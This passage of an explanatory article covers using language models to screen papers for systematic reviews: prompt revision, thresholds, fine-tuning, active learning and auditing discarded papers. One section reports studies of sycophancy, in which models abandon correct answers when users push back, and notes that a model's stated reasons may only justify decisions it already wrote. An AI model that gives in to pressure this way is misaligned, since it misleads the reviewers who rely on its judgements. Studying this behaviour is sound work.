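| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Kotte calls Zephyr lenient and says that Mistral and Qwen2.5 overcorrect. Zephyr had been through heavy preference training, yet it under-reported offensive posts, whereas the RLHF models that Zhang and colleagues tested tended to over-report abuse. The direction of the skew also changes with the task. Mistral and Qwen2.5 overcorrected on hate speech, but on offensive language they missed harmful posts at a higher rate than they wrongly flagged harmless ones.

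Zephyr estimated that 43.0% of the posts in the hate speech test were hateful, which was exactly right because its misses and false alarms happened to cancel out.

Changing the prompt changed the errors but did not remove them. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer reduced the share of hate speech that Zephyr missed from 31.6% to 20.2%, but slightly increased the share that the other two models missed. On posts about abortion, all three models underestimated the share expressing opposition, whichever prompt was used. The true share was 67.5%, and the estimates ranged from 25.0% to 53.9%.

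As Kotte acknowledges, the three models differ in both pretraining and later training, so the audit can't establish why they made different errors. It is still good evidence against a single "RLHF direction". A review team can't predict whether a model will keep too many papers or too few just from knowing that it went through RLHF. These results don't show that preference training has no effect, and it clearly had one in Nguyen's test.

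### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could find out where a filter's skew comes from by running successive checkpoints of one open model on the same labelled reviews with the same prompt. OLMo 3 would suit this well because its developers released the pretrained model and a checkpoint after each later stage. Its training data is also public, so researchers could check whether it contained the reviews. If recall fell between two checkpoints, the training between them would be responsible. Comparing d′ and c between those checkpoints would then show whether the model had become worse at recognising relevant papers or more inclined to discard them.

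The researchers should also measure recall separately for different kinds of paper, such as papers with common terms and papers with rare ones. A gap in recall comes from pretraining if the pretrained model already has it, or from preference training if it first appears after that stage.

A pretrained model may not answer the question at all, so Laubrock compared the probabilities of the two possible answers and excluded cases where they totalled less than 30% from the statistical comparisons. The order of the options also affects the model's answer. The pretrained OLMo 2 labelled 89% of the chat messages as AI-written with one order and none with the other, so Laubrock averaged the results from both orders.

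Holding the prompt fixed isolates the effect of training, but only for that prompt. When Laubrock changed the stated share of AI texts, the pretrained models' answers shifted by 6% to 51% of the amount that probability theory implies. After later training, the answers of five of the six models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. An instruction to be strict might likewise have little effect on a pretrained filter and a large effect on its tuned version. The researchers should therefore run every checkpoint with several prompts.

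The test also needs many relevant papers. Suppose a collection contains 88 of them, and after one stage the model discards 14 it used to keep and keeps 5 it used to discard. Recall falls by 10 percentage points. But if each of the 19 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. With twice as many papers and the same proportions, it would occur less than 1% of the time.

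Released checkpoints always follow the developer's order of training, and the order can matter. Barnhart and colleagues found that preference training changed Llama 3's associations less if instruction tuning came first. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gets around this by training one pretrained model through the later stages in different orders. It uses balanced data in every stage before the last, so the last stage generally starts from a model without a strong preference. Repeating each run with several seeds would show how much of a change is due to chance.

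No published study appears to have run this test on paper screening. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, comparing a small model before and after training on one review's own decisions. That comparison measures the effect of training on a review's labels, but not the effect of the model's earlier general instruction tuning or preference training.

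The basic version would take little computing time. Running the 8,323 Konstanz papers through four checkpoints, with both orders of the options, would take 66,584 judgements. Braun collected 152,040 answers from four open models, one of them with 70 billion parameters, in under eleven hours on four graphics processors.

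## Correcting the filter by revising its instructions

A review team can always rewrite a filter's prompt, even though it can rarely retrain the model. If the filter discards papers on virtual reality in genomics as too specialised, an instruction to keep them may solve the problem, whether the tendency came from pretraining, preference training or the prompt itself.

### The revision loop

Reviewers first label a sample of papers without seeing the filter's answers. The filter then judges the same papers and gives a reason for each decision. Where it disagrees with a label, the reviewers read its reason and decide which was wrong. If the label was wrong, they correct it. If the filter was wrong, they rewrite the part of the instructions that allowed the mistake. They then run the filter on the whole sample again, because a change that recovers one paper may lose another. They repeat this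 until further changes stop helping, then test the final instructions on labelled papers they didn't use for the rewriting.

LLMSurver supports this loop. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which people inspect a sample of the model's explanations and use them to refine the criteria.

A model's stated reason may not be what led to its decision. LLMSurver's prompt has the model write its decision before its reason, so the reason may just justify the decision already written. Researchers can use the reason to guess which instruction to change, then run the filter again to check whether the change works.

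The sample also needs enough relevant papers. A random sample of 200 papers from the Konstanz collection would contain only about two relevant ones. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* suggests concentrating on papers where two models disagree or where a model gives a middling probability. These papers help reveal faults in the criteria, but the error rate on them is a poor estimate of the rate for the whole collection, because they leave out easy cases and confident mistakes.

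Using the test records to choose a filter's configuration makes the final test less reliable. Zabaleta and Lin labelled 2,000 records, 52 of them relevant, and set aside 1,800 for evaluation. They then used those 1,800 to choose the most precise configuration that kept every relevant paper. Its perfect recall is therefore probably a little overstated, since one of several configurations may keep everything partly by luck.

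### Eight prompts for one model

Joos and colleagues revised their prompt for Llama 3.1 8B to reduce false exclusions. They had wanted few false inclusions, so their original prompt told the model to discard a paper if it was unclear whether the paper visualised network data. They wrote six alternatives, either from scratch or by editing earlier versions, and had GPT-5 write another.

In the table, "task explained" means the model was told that a person would check the papers it kept but nobody would check the ones it discarded, so wrongly discarding a paper was much worse than wrongly keeping one.

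| Prompt | Relevant papers missed (of 88) | Irrelevant papers kept (of 8,235) |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules; discard when unclear | 16 | 98 |
| Original rules; include when unclear | 8 | 176 |
| Original rules; include when unclear; task explained | 6 | 215 |
| No detailed rules; discard only when certain | 1 | 1,690 |
| No detailed rules; discard only when certain; task explained | 1 | 1,688 |
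| No detailed rules; discard only when certain; task explained; keep manual work low | 1 | 1,789 |
| GPT-5's rules and examples; discard when uncertain | 7 | 475 |
| GPT-5's rules and examples; include when uncertain | 0 | 3,956 |

Changing one word of the original prompt, from DISCARD to INCLUDE, halved the number of missed papers. Part of the filter's strictness therefore came from the researchers' own instruction. The change let in only 78 more irrelevant papers, which a person could screen in under two hours at 89 seconds each.

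Looser prompts required far more screening. When the detailed rules were replaced with an instruction to discard papers only when certain, the model missed one relevant paper but kept about 1,700 irrelevant ones. Compared with the prompt that missed six, this recovered five papers but added about 36 hours of screening. With the prompt that missed nothing, the model kept almost half the collection.

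The effect of an edit depended on the rest of the prompt. Telling the model to include uncertain papers increased false inclusions by less than a factor of two under the original rules, but by a factor of eight under GPT-5's rules. Asking the model to keep manual work low backfired, adding about 100 false inclusions.

The new prompts mostly made the model more willing to include papers, and hardly improved its ability to tell relevant ones from irrelevant ones. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) stayed between 3.0 and 3.4 for every prompt except the last, whose perfect recall prevents an exact calculation. Among the other prompts, the criterion (c) fell from +0.68 with the original to about −0.75 with the loosest. If the filter had given probabilities, lowering the cut-off might have had much the same effect.

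A more specific correction might have worked better. The model had often rejected papers because network analysis was not their main focus, but none of the seven new prompts stated that such papers could qualify.

The researchers wrote the new prompts after reading the model's reasons for its 16 misses, then scored the prompts on the same collection. Most of the changes were general enough that they would probably raise recall on other papers too, but perhaps not by as much. The experiment also covered only one topic and one small model.

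### Deciding who was wrong

*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* compared human decisions with those of two or three models on 1,044 papers from six software engineering reviews, and sorted the disagreements by cause. The table adds up the study's counts.

| Cause | Relevant papers lost | Irrelevant papers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Model inferred the wrong topic or misapplied a rule | 14 | 22 |
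| Unclear whether a related topic was close enough to the paper's main focus | 5 | 18 |
| Unclear boundary of a term | 12 | 7 |
| Abstract left out information | 10 | 3 |
| Model relied too much on keywords | 0 | 8 |
| People made a mistake | 4 | 1 |
| Criteria combined by the wrong rule | 4 | 0 |

Better definitions can resolve disagreements over what a term means. One model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not count the company as part of the software industry. The researcher, who counted any company that develops software, could have put that definition in the criteria.

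Other errors call for a change in the software. In a review of time pressure, a paper needed to meet only one of two inclusion criteria, but the models sometimes required both. The researchers reran the screening with the models judging each criterion separately and a program combining the answers. This revealed four wrongly excluded papers. Huotala and colleagues found that combining separate judgements this way reduced performance only slightly overall.

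Some errors persist even when the instructions are clear. One review covered papers on using AI to test software and explicitly excluded papers on testing AI systems, but the models still confused the two. In the time-pressure review, one model often gave a correct reason followed by the wrong decision, probably because it mishandled the word "not" in an exclusion criterion. If an abstract omits the relevant fact, better definitions can't supply it, and the prompt can only specify what the model should do when it is unsure.

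In four cases, people had overlooked relevant papers. Two reviewers missed a paper about time pressure and improvisation in a software team that both models found. If the reviewers had treated their labels as final, they would have counted the paper as a false inclusion and perhaps tightened the criteria to exclude it.

Rechecking only the papers on which reviewers and the model disagree can make a filter look better than it is. Any label that changes will then match the model's, while papers that both wrongly discarded stay discarded. Reviewers can reduce this bias by also rechecking a random sample of the papers on which they agreed with the model.

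The study's recommendations, which were not tested, include defining criteria more precisely. Huotala and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, tested rewritten criteria from seven reviews that had caused particular disagreement among models, running eight models on 448 papers. They spelled out abbreviations such as "CI", which can mean continuous integration or confidence interval, and split compound criteria into separate ones. They also removed criteria that an abstract can't settle, turned negative statements into positive ones, and took definitions of vague terms from the reviews.

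Recall improved slightly, and the overall effect was modest. But the researchers applied general rules of good wording instead of going through the models' mistakes paper by paper, so they did not test the full loop. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Józwiak and colleagues in which optimising the prompt raised recall by 3.7% to 37.1%, depending on the model. That experiment used 100 papers on which models had disagreed most, and wording probably matters more for those papers than in an ordinary collection.

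### Criteria that shift

Reading borderline cases can change reviewers' understanding of their criteria. *Accelerating Discovery* (Matalonga, Amalfitano and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening in a search for documents on testing context-aware aircraft software, which adapts to its surroundings. Three researchers independently judged 58 documents as relevant, irrelevant or doubtful, and combined their votes. They then revised the prompt repeatedly over about four months. After each change, they measured the share of their rejected documents that the model also rejected. One version reached 79%, below their target.

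One useful edit was to phrase every rule as a criterion for selecting documents. The team replaced an instruction to reject operating manuals with one to select documents that are not operating manuals. This added a negative, which Huotala and colleagues advise against, so neither wording is safe to adopt without a test.

While reading the model's answers, the researchers realised that they now interpreted the criteria differently. They chose nine of the 58 documents, some because the model had judged them consistently across versions and others at random. The same three people judged these again, without knowing where the model had consistently disagreed with them, and revised their consensus. The same version of the prompt, with the same model, then received a different score.

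Matalonga and colleagues call this a "reinforcing loop" and list it as a threat to the validity of their results. The shift may be an improvement if the difficult cases exposed a vague criterion, but it may also pull the reviewers towards whatever distinction the model happens to draw.

Their measure of success can't separate these possibilities, because a filter that rejected everything would match 100% of the team's rejections. In the sample of 58, the final prompt scored highest on rejections but matched none of the team's relevant or doubtful verdicts. In a larger sample of 368 documents, agreement was 96%, but the team does not report recall. The team had also run earlier versions of the prompt on this larger sample, so the documents were not entirely new.

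When a criterion changes, the team has to redo the decisions it made under the old one, which it can do quickly by running the model again. Suppose reviewers have screened 5,000 of 10,000 papers when they decide that truck makers count as part of the software industry. If they apply the new definition only to the remaining papers, two similar studies of truck makers could get opposite decisions because one came earlier in the list.

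Redoing the human labels takes longer, but otherwise the team would score the filter against a definition it has abandoned. Matalonga and colleagues rejudged only nine documents, so the other 49 labels still reflected their earlier understanding. It would be safer to relabel every paper the new wording might affect, without looking at the model's answers, and then label a fresh sample for the final test.

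### Arguing with the model

If a reviewer skips the written criteria and tells the model in a chat, "I think this paper should be included", the model may agree even if the reviewer is wrong. This tendency to go along with the user is called sycophancy.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which asking "are you sure?" made models change their answers in 46% of classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. The models tested are now old.

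Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven much newer models. They gave each model a question, an answer it had already produced and one line from a user, then asked it to answer again. Because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure, they repeated each exchange without the user's line and subtracted the share of answers that still changed. The table shows the results for four models on 240 short moral dilemmas, in percentage points.

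| Model | User fairly confidently states the opposite view | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

A model that resists one kind of pressure may give in to the other, so a single "are you sure?" test can't show that a model is safe to argue with. Claude Opus 5 did not noticeably change its answers under either kind.

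The effect was much larger when a model's answers already varied from run to run. On ten such dilemmas, the opposing view raised Sonnet 5's rate of changed answers by 91.7 points. Borderline papers are the closest equivalent in screening, and reviewers are also most likely to dispute those papers.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they could answer correctly even when the options were swapped. All three agreed with wrong opinions more often after several rounds of them than after one.

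A model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake or giving in to the user, and Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems to tell the two apart. When the user mildly questioned its answer, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers much more often than right ones, a difference of 65.2 points. It often redid the calculation under pressure, and when it did, it usually reached the right answer. When the user stated the opposite answer, Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and mostly showed no new work.

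Results from other experiments differ on whether a bare challenge helps. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such challenges made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the outcome depends on how much a model may write before it answers again. A filter that must begin its reply with INCLUDE or DISCARD has little room to re-examine the abstract unless the model reasons before replying.

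Many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference training, because people and reward models often favour agreeable answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this by testing three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each main stage of training. In one test, they challenged the models' correct answers to mathematical and medical questions. OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers 78.4% of the time after pretraining, 60.5% after instruction tuning and 63.8% after preference training. In the other two models, preference training lowered the rate.

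Across three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The figures for pretrained models are less reliable because those models often gave incoherent replies, which the researchers removed. Still, the comparison of later stages is evidence against RLHF, or any preference training, being the main cause of sycophancy. A team can't avoid sycophancy just by choosing a model that has had less preference training.

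None of these experiments involved screening papers, so the rates may differ in a filter. A team could measure its own filter's rate by challenging decisions known to be correct, with a control like Huang and Zhang's.

### Written corrections and fresh contexts

Reviewers can avoid much of this risk by putting each correction into the written criteria and having the model judge the paper again in a new context, without the earlier verdict or the argument about it. For the display-wall paper, they could add that a wall-sized display counts as an immersive environment even if the abstract doesn't mention virtual reality. They would then run the new prompt on every paper to see which other verdicts the rule changed.

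In a fresh context, the model can't see which verdict the reviewer wants for a particular paper or be influenced by its own previous answer. Huang and Zhang found that, even without pressure, models kept an answer already in the conversation more often than they would have produced it afresh. Continuing the same chat can therefore preserve a wrong verdict as well as overturn a right one.

Colleagues can read a written rule and test it on other papers, even if the rule is a bad one. If a model instead changes its verdict on a paper because a user objects in a chat, the correction affects only that paper, and nobody can tell whether it should apply to others.

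In *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025) point out that working in separate chats leaves no lasting record of what a researcher has verified. They interviewed eight researchers who use language models for academic writing, one of whom used several chats to stop earlier paragraphs from "polluting the context" for new ones. A review team can keep a record by saving each version of the prompt with the reason for the change, the decisions that version produced and the labels that people revised.

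## Correcting the filter with reviewers' labels

Reviewers often find it easier to decide whether a paper belongs in a review than to write a rule that explains the decision. Their labels (include or exclude) can correct a filter without changing the written criteria. A team can put labelled papers in the prompt, use the labels to choose a cut-off for the model's score, or train the model on the labelled papers. It can also train a second, simpler model to choose which papers people should read next.

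### Labelled examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting means including a few solved examples in the prompt. *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* tested this with GPT-4.1 mini on ten medical reviews. Recall averaged 46% when the prompt gave only the criteria, and adding randomly chosen labelled papers raised it to 53%.

Examples similar to the paper being judged helped more. The study grouped each review's papers into 3 to 10 clusters by meaning, then picked one included and two excluded papers from each cluster. The model judged each paper using the examples from that paper's cluster. Precision fell from 60% to 54%, while average recall rose to 64%, so the filter still missed more than a third of the relevant papers.

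Similar examples could correct a model that undervalues one subfield. Including an accepted paper on virtual reality in genomics in the prompt, for instance, would indicate that such applications are relevant. But the study took its examples from finished reviews. In a new review, people would first have to find a relevant paper in each cluster, and they are least likely to have one in the subfields that the filter undervalues.

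Examples don't always help. In *LGAR*, Jaumann, Wiedholz and Friedrich (2025) added two examples to a prompt that asked for a relevance score and saw no improvement.

### Moving the threshold

If a filter gives each paper a score, the team can lower the cut-off to recover relevant papers, but it will also have to read more irrelevant ones. Jaumann and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B score papers against the criteria and used a second model to break ties. Across 26 reviews, the top fifth of the ranking contained 82% of the relevant papers on average, and the top half contained 94%, so reading another 30% of the collection would find another 12% of the relevant papers.

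*TiAb Review Plugin* points out that the best cut-off depends on the share of papers that are relevant, so one that worked for one review may not suit the next. A team also can't assume that a score of 0.05 means a 5% chance of relevance, because *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) found poor calibration in screening too.

*Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* (2026) averaged two models' probabilities for 3,233 papers and set the cut-off at 0.90, where the sorted values began to fall steeply. This kept 569 papers. Measured against human decisions, recall was 91% and precision 93%. The team considered this excellent for a rapid search for software tools, but a systematic review usually needs higher recall. *SESR-Eval* (2025) suggests aiming for at least 95% recall with precision of around 50%. It also found that the F1 score peaked in the middle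 of the models' rating scale, so choosing the cut-off with the best F1 loses recall that a lower cut-off would keep.

A more direct method is for reviewers to label a random sample and set the cut-off just low enough to keep every relevant paper in it. If the sample contains n relevant papers, another relevant paper is equally likely to rank in any of the n + 1 positions among them, so its chance of ranking below them all, and so being missed, is 1/(n + 1). With 19 relevant papers in the sample, expected recall on the rest of the collection is 95%, although there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that it will be under 90%. If 1% of papers are relevant, reviewers would need to label about 1,900 to find 19.

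A team can avoid this work by using earlier reviews to set the cut-off. *The emergence of Large Language Models (LLM) as a tool* (2024) summarises an experiment by Wang, Scells and others, who concluded that this kind of calibration makes language models practical for reaching a target recall. The method depends on the new review resembling the earlier ones.

A single cut-off can correct a bias that shifts every paper's score equally, but not one that lowers the scores of a single subfield. Suppose 100 of 10,000 papers are relevant, 80 of them mainstream and 20 from an undervalued subfield. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for irrelevant papers, 3 for relevant mainstream papers and 1.5 for relevant papers from the subfield.

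| Cut-off | Mainstream papers kept (of 80) | Subfield papers kept (of 20) | Overall recall | Irrelevant papers kept (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 75 | 10 | 85% | 661 |
| 0.7 | 79 | 16 | 95% | 2,395 |
| 0 | 80 | 19 | 99% | 4,950 |

At a cut-off of 0.7, overall recall meets the usual 95% target, but four of the five relevant papers missed come from the subfield. To recover most of those four, reviewers would have to read half the irrelevant papers. A separate cut-off for the subfield would be more efficient if the software could identify the subfield's papers. But to set one by the method above, reviewers would already need to have found 19 of the subfield's 20 relevant papers.

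### Fine-tuning on one review's decisions

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it is more likely to reproduce the reviewers' decisions. Unlike changing the threshold, fine-tuning can change the order of the papers, so it can raise the scores of papers from an undervalued subfield if the training labels include enough of them.

Yamoah and colleagues fine-tuned a model with only 1.2 billion parameters to screen papers for a review of generative AI in undergraduate computer science education. People had already screened all 8,694 titles and abstracts. The researchers trained the model on 315 of these and tested it on another 56. Training took about two minutes on one graphics processor. They then ran the model on 8,277 more papers, where it kept 31 of the 34 relevant ones (91.18%) and discarded 86.38% of the irrelevant ones.

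Before training, the model kept all 34 relevant papers, but also nearly 94% of the irrelevant ones. Fine-tuning reduced the false inclusions from about 7,700 to about 1,120, but the model then missed three relevant papers. Only 2.69% of the papers the fine-tuned model kept were relevant. Because the test had so few relevant papers, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is wide, from about 76% to 98%.

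Yamoah and colleagues state that none of the 8,277 papers was in the training or test set, and the counts support this. The set of 371 contained 138 relevant papers and the 8,277 contained only 34, so the larger group could not have included the whole set. Together, the two groups contain 172 relevant papers, which fits the researchers' statement that the review had more than 150. But taking 371 from 8,694 leaves 8,323, and the researchers do not explain what happened to the other 46. They also say in one place that all 371 papers were training data, which would undermine the test on 56 papers but not the larger test.

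The supply of labels is a more serious limit. The 371 training papers included 80% of the review's relevant papers. Only 2% of the papers in the review were relevant, so reviewers picking papers at random would have to read about 6,100 to find the 121 relevant ones used for training. The experiment shows that a very small model can learn a review's decisions, but a team starting without labels would have finished most of the screening before it could train this one.

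Labels alone don't show why a paper belongs in a review. *CARF* (Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help, using a review of how researchers determine causes of death. A DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters judged 3,833 papers and wrote out its reasoning without access to the reviewers' labels. Its judgments differed from the labels on 1,346 papers, and for each of these an expert wrote a note on what was wrong with the reasoning. The researchers then trained a model with 14 billion parameters in several ways and tested each version on 1,000 other papers.

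| Training | Relevant papers missed (of 166) | Irrelevant papers kept (of 834) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' labels only | 15 | 106 |
| Larger model's reasoning and decisions | 6 | 325 |
| Larger model's reasoning, reviewers' labels and experts' notes | 6 | 119 |
| None (Claude Sonnet 5) | 13 | 117 |
| None (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 10 | 149 |

The filter trained with experts' notes missed nine fewer relevant papers than the one trained on labels alone, and let in only 13 more irrelevant ones. Unlike a label, a note can identify the fact that should have decided the case. However, the researchers trained each version only once, and the confidence intervals for recall overlap. Recall was 92.2% with 100 notes and 96.4% with 500, and did not rise further with the remaining notes.

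Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training for the review, did about as well as the model trained on labels alone. A team should therefore test a strong general model on its own sample before paying experts to write hundreds of notes.

### Active learning

Fine-tuning usually happens once, on labels that already exist. In active learning, people keep labelling, and a model chooses which papers they see next. The procedure is older than today's language models, and the ranker is often a simple classifier:

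1. Reviewers label a few papers, including at least one relevant and one irrelevant.
2. The software trains a ranker on those labels.
3. The ranker estimates the probability p that each unlabelled paper is relevant.
4. The software shows reviewers either the papers with the highest p or the papers it is least certain about.
5. Reviewers label these papers, and the software adds the labels to the training set and retrains the ranker.
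6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the team meets a stopping rule, a subject for the next section.

If p is the ranker's estimated probability that a paper is relevant, a common measure of its uncertainty is 1 − max(p, 1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5. Reviewers give the ranker more information about borderline cases by labelling the papers it is uncertain about, but they find relevant papers sooner if they label the top-ranked ones.

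The best-known open tool is ASReview, introduced in *Open Source Software for Efficient and Transparent Reviews* (2020). It re-ranks the remaining papers after each label, so a correction takes effect immediately. Once reviewers accept one paper on virtual reality in genomics, similar papers move up the list. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a review of methods for detecting lies from language, used ASReview to choose 415 reports for full reading.

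But reviewers have to see such a paper first. Singh, Thomas and Shawe-Taylor (2018) found in *Improving Active Learning in Systematic Reviews* that a simple version of active learning favours papers similar to one another. Papers from a subfield with no accepted example can therefore stay near the bottom of the ranking. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of frameworks for classifying risks from AI, nearly missed a paper this way. The team knew of four key papers in advance, but only three had appeared when it checked. The fourth was several thousand places further down. The team then switched to a different ranking model and continued screening. Checking for known papers can reveal a gap like this, but only in subfields the team already knows about.

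### Starting without labels

At the start of a review, the ranker has no labels to learn from, which researchers call the cold-start problem. *Autodiscover* (2026) treats it as a central difficulty of active learning for reviews, along with the rarity of relevant papers. If 1% of papers are relevant, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A language model can help because it can rank papers using only the written criteria.

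Akinseloyin, Jiang and Paladel (2025), in *Weakly supervised active learning for abstract screening leveraging LLM-based pseudo-labeling*, used this ranking to train a simple classifier without any human labels. They turned the inclusion criteria of 28 medical reviews into questions, and three cheap language models answered them for each abstract. The software converted the answers into scores and combined them with a measure of how close the abstract was in meaning to the criteria. It then labelled the top 2.5% of papers relevant and the bottom 2.5% irrelevant, and trained the classifier on these "pseudo-labels". Running the language models on 66,677 abstracts cost $66.21.

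The classifier's recall averaged 99.8% on the 20 reviews of treatments and 99.4% on the eight reviews of diagnostic tests, and it exceeded 95% in every review. The researchers estimated that it would reduce screening work by an average of 42–43%. People would still have to read more than half the papers, but few methods miss such a small share of the relevant ones.

The researchers also trained the classifier on the true labels of the same papers. Recall fell to 29.8% on the treatment reviews and 14.4% on the diagnostic ones, probably because the classifier had far fewer positive examples and discarded too much. In the treatment reviews, only about half of the top 2.5% were relevant, so many of the pseudo-labels were wrong. Those errors had probably taught the classifier to keep papers that merely resembled relevant ones.

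Training the classifier does not seem to have improved the ranking. The researchers found that stopping at exactly 95% recall would save reviewers 66% to 68% of their work with the classifier and 70% with the language models' own combined ranking on the same benchmark. The classifier's main contribution was therefore a cautious cut-off that needed no labels, though it might not be as cautious on a new review.

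Pseudo-labels can also start an active-learning cycle, in which human labels replace them as reviewers reach each paper. Akinseloyin and colleagues simulated this on two reviews. In one, which had 53 relevant papers among 8,963, starting with pseudo-labels took 366 rounds of labelling one paper each to reach 95% recall, compared with 549 for the best alternative starting method. In the other, it took 80 rounds, compared with 179.

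### Training on the model's own errors

When a model's rankings supply the training labels, the next model learns the first model's errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 papers, the top 2.5% would contain about 65 relevant mainstream papers but only five or six relevant papers from the undervalued subfield. The ratio in the training set would be about 12 to 1, compared with a true ratio of 4 to 1. A classifier trained on this set would learn little about the subfield. If its top papers then became the next training set, the imbalance could grow with each round.

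The second row of the table from Agarwal and colleagues shows a smaller model inheriting errors from a larger one. The larger model had disagreed with the reviewers on 35% of the training papers, and the smaller model trained on its decisions kept 39% of the irrelevant papers in the test. Replacing the larger model's decisions with reviewers' labels and adding experts' notes removed 68% of the clearly irrelevant papers that the smaller model had kept, but only 50% of the borderline ones. The researchers made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

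*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found a more extreme effect in mathematics, where training rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model was increasingly rewarded for answers that were consistent but wrong, and its performance tended to collapse. Taking the majority answers from a fixed earlier copy of the model kept training stable. In a filter, fixed labels would similarly stop errors from compounding, but any mistakes already in them would remain.

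A small set of human labels can correct some of this bias. Prediction-powered inference has people label a sample, estimates the model's bias from the average difference between its labels and theirs, and subtracts that bias from the model's result for the whole collection. Suppose a model labels 5% of a collection relevant. In a random sample of 500 papers, it labels 25 relevant and people label 10. The model's figure is three percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the collection is 2%. *ABC-Align* (2026) builds a similar correction into a model's training, allowing a little bias to reduce random error. Like a single threshold, an average correction can hide opposite errors in different subfields. Estimating the error for each subfield requires enough labels from each one.

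### Learning the reviewers' blind spots

Human labels also contain errors. Suppose the criteria allow interview studies, but the one person who labels the training papers habitually rejects them. A model fine-tuned on those labels may learn to exclude interview studies too. If the same person labelled the test papers, these exclusions would count as correct in the test.

High agreement between reviewers does little to protect against wrong labels. The three people who labelled papers for Yamoah and colleagues agreed on more than 99% of a shared set of 273. If relevant papers were as common in that set as in the whole review, only about five of the 273 would be relevant, and the reviewers could have disagreed on two of those five and still exceeded 99%. Any mistakes that all three made would not have lowered their agreement at all.

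Active learning can amplify a single mistake. If a reviewer wrongly rejects the first genomics paper, the ranker may push similar papers down the list, where nobody reads them. *FAST²* (2017) describes two ways to limit this. Several people can label each paper and settle disagreements by majority vote. This corrects errors before the ranker learns much from them, but it takes far more work. Or the team can wait until screening ends and recheck the labels that conflict with the ranking, such as rejections of papers that had been near the top. This takes less work, but the ranker will have been learning from the mistakes throughout screening.

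Agarwal and colleagues used a model's disagreements to find doubtful labels before training. This method caught 11 of 14 known labelling errors in a trial. The experts also changed 114 screening decisions later, when they wrote their notes.

This kind of check works best when the model has not learned from the labels it is checking. If a reviewer consistently mislabels some kind of paper, a model fine-tuned on those labels will tend to make the same mistake, and the wrong labels will no longer stand out. A team that suspects this could ask someone who has seen neither the earlier labels nor the model's answers to label a sample using only the written criteria.

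## Checking the papers the model discarded

Reviewers who read only the papers a filter keeps find the irrelevant ones it kept but miss the relevant ones it discarded. On the Konstanz papers, a team checking GPT-5's results this way would find all 58 irrelevant papers among the 138 kept, but none of the eight relevant papers among the 8,185 discarded.

If the team made the criteria stricter or trained the filter on the 58 corrections, the filter would probably keep fewer irrelevant papers. It might also discard more relevant ones, but the team wouldn't notice unless someone read some of the discarded papers.

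### Partial verification

One-sided checking also distorts measurements of recall. Partial verification bias arises when people establish the right answer for only some cases and the results of the test being evaluated influence which ones. In the extreme case, a team that checked only the papers its filter kept would measure a recall of 100%, however many relevant papers the filter had discarded.

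*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* describes a milder case. Two human workflows and two language models screened 1,131 records on the social meaning of gaze, and the team sought the full text of every record that at least one of the four had kept. It found 316 eligible studies, of which the lead reviewer had kept 262, a recall of 82.9%. But nobody checked the 209 records that all four had rejected. If 20 of those were eligible, the lead reviewer's recall would fall to 78%.

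A later run of GPT-5.4 kept 13 of the 209 abstracts. The team reread those 13 and found that 11 were clearly off topic, but two should have gone to full-text reading. The team therefore calls its figures "operational recall".

### How many discarded papers to read

The direct remedy is an audit, in which people read a random sample of the discarded papers. Suppose a team reads 300 of GPT-5's 8,185 and finds nothing relevant. The sampled share s is 300/8,185, or 3.7%, so any one relevant paper had a 96.3% chance of escaping the sample. If m relevant papers were in the pile, the chance that all of them escaped is about (1 − s)^m. To find how many could be missing at 95% confidence, we solve

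(1 − s)^m = 0.05.

Even if a sample of 300 discarded papers contains no relevant ones, the filter may have missed up to about 80. It kept 80 relevant papers, so its recall could be as low as 50%. GPT-5 actually missed eight, and a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 74% of the time. Finding none therefore doesn't show whether the filter missed eight papers or 80.

Lawyers use similar filters to find documents for court cases, and they call the share of discarded documents that are relevant "elusion" (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, 2021). The clean sample of 300 puts elusion below about 1%, but 1% of this pile is as many papers as the filter found.

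The table gives the result of the same calculation for larger samples, with reading time at 89 seconds a paper.

| Discarded papers read, none relevant | Relevant papers that could still be missing | Lowest recall at 95% confidence | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80 | 50% | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 22 | 78% | 25 hours |
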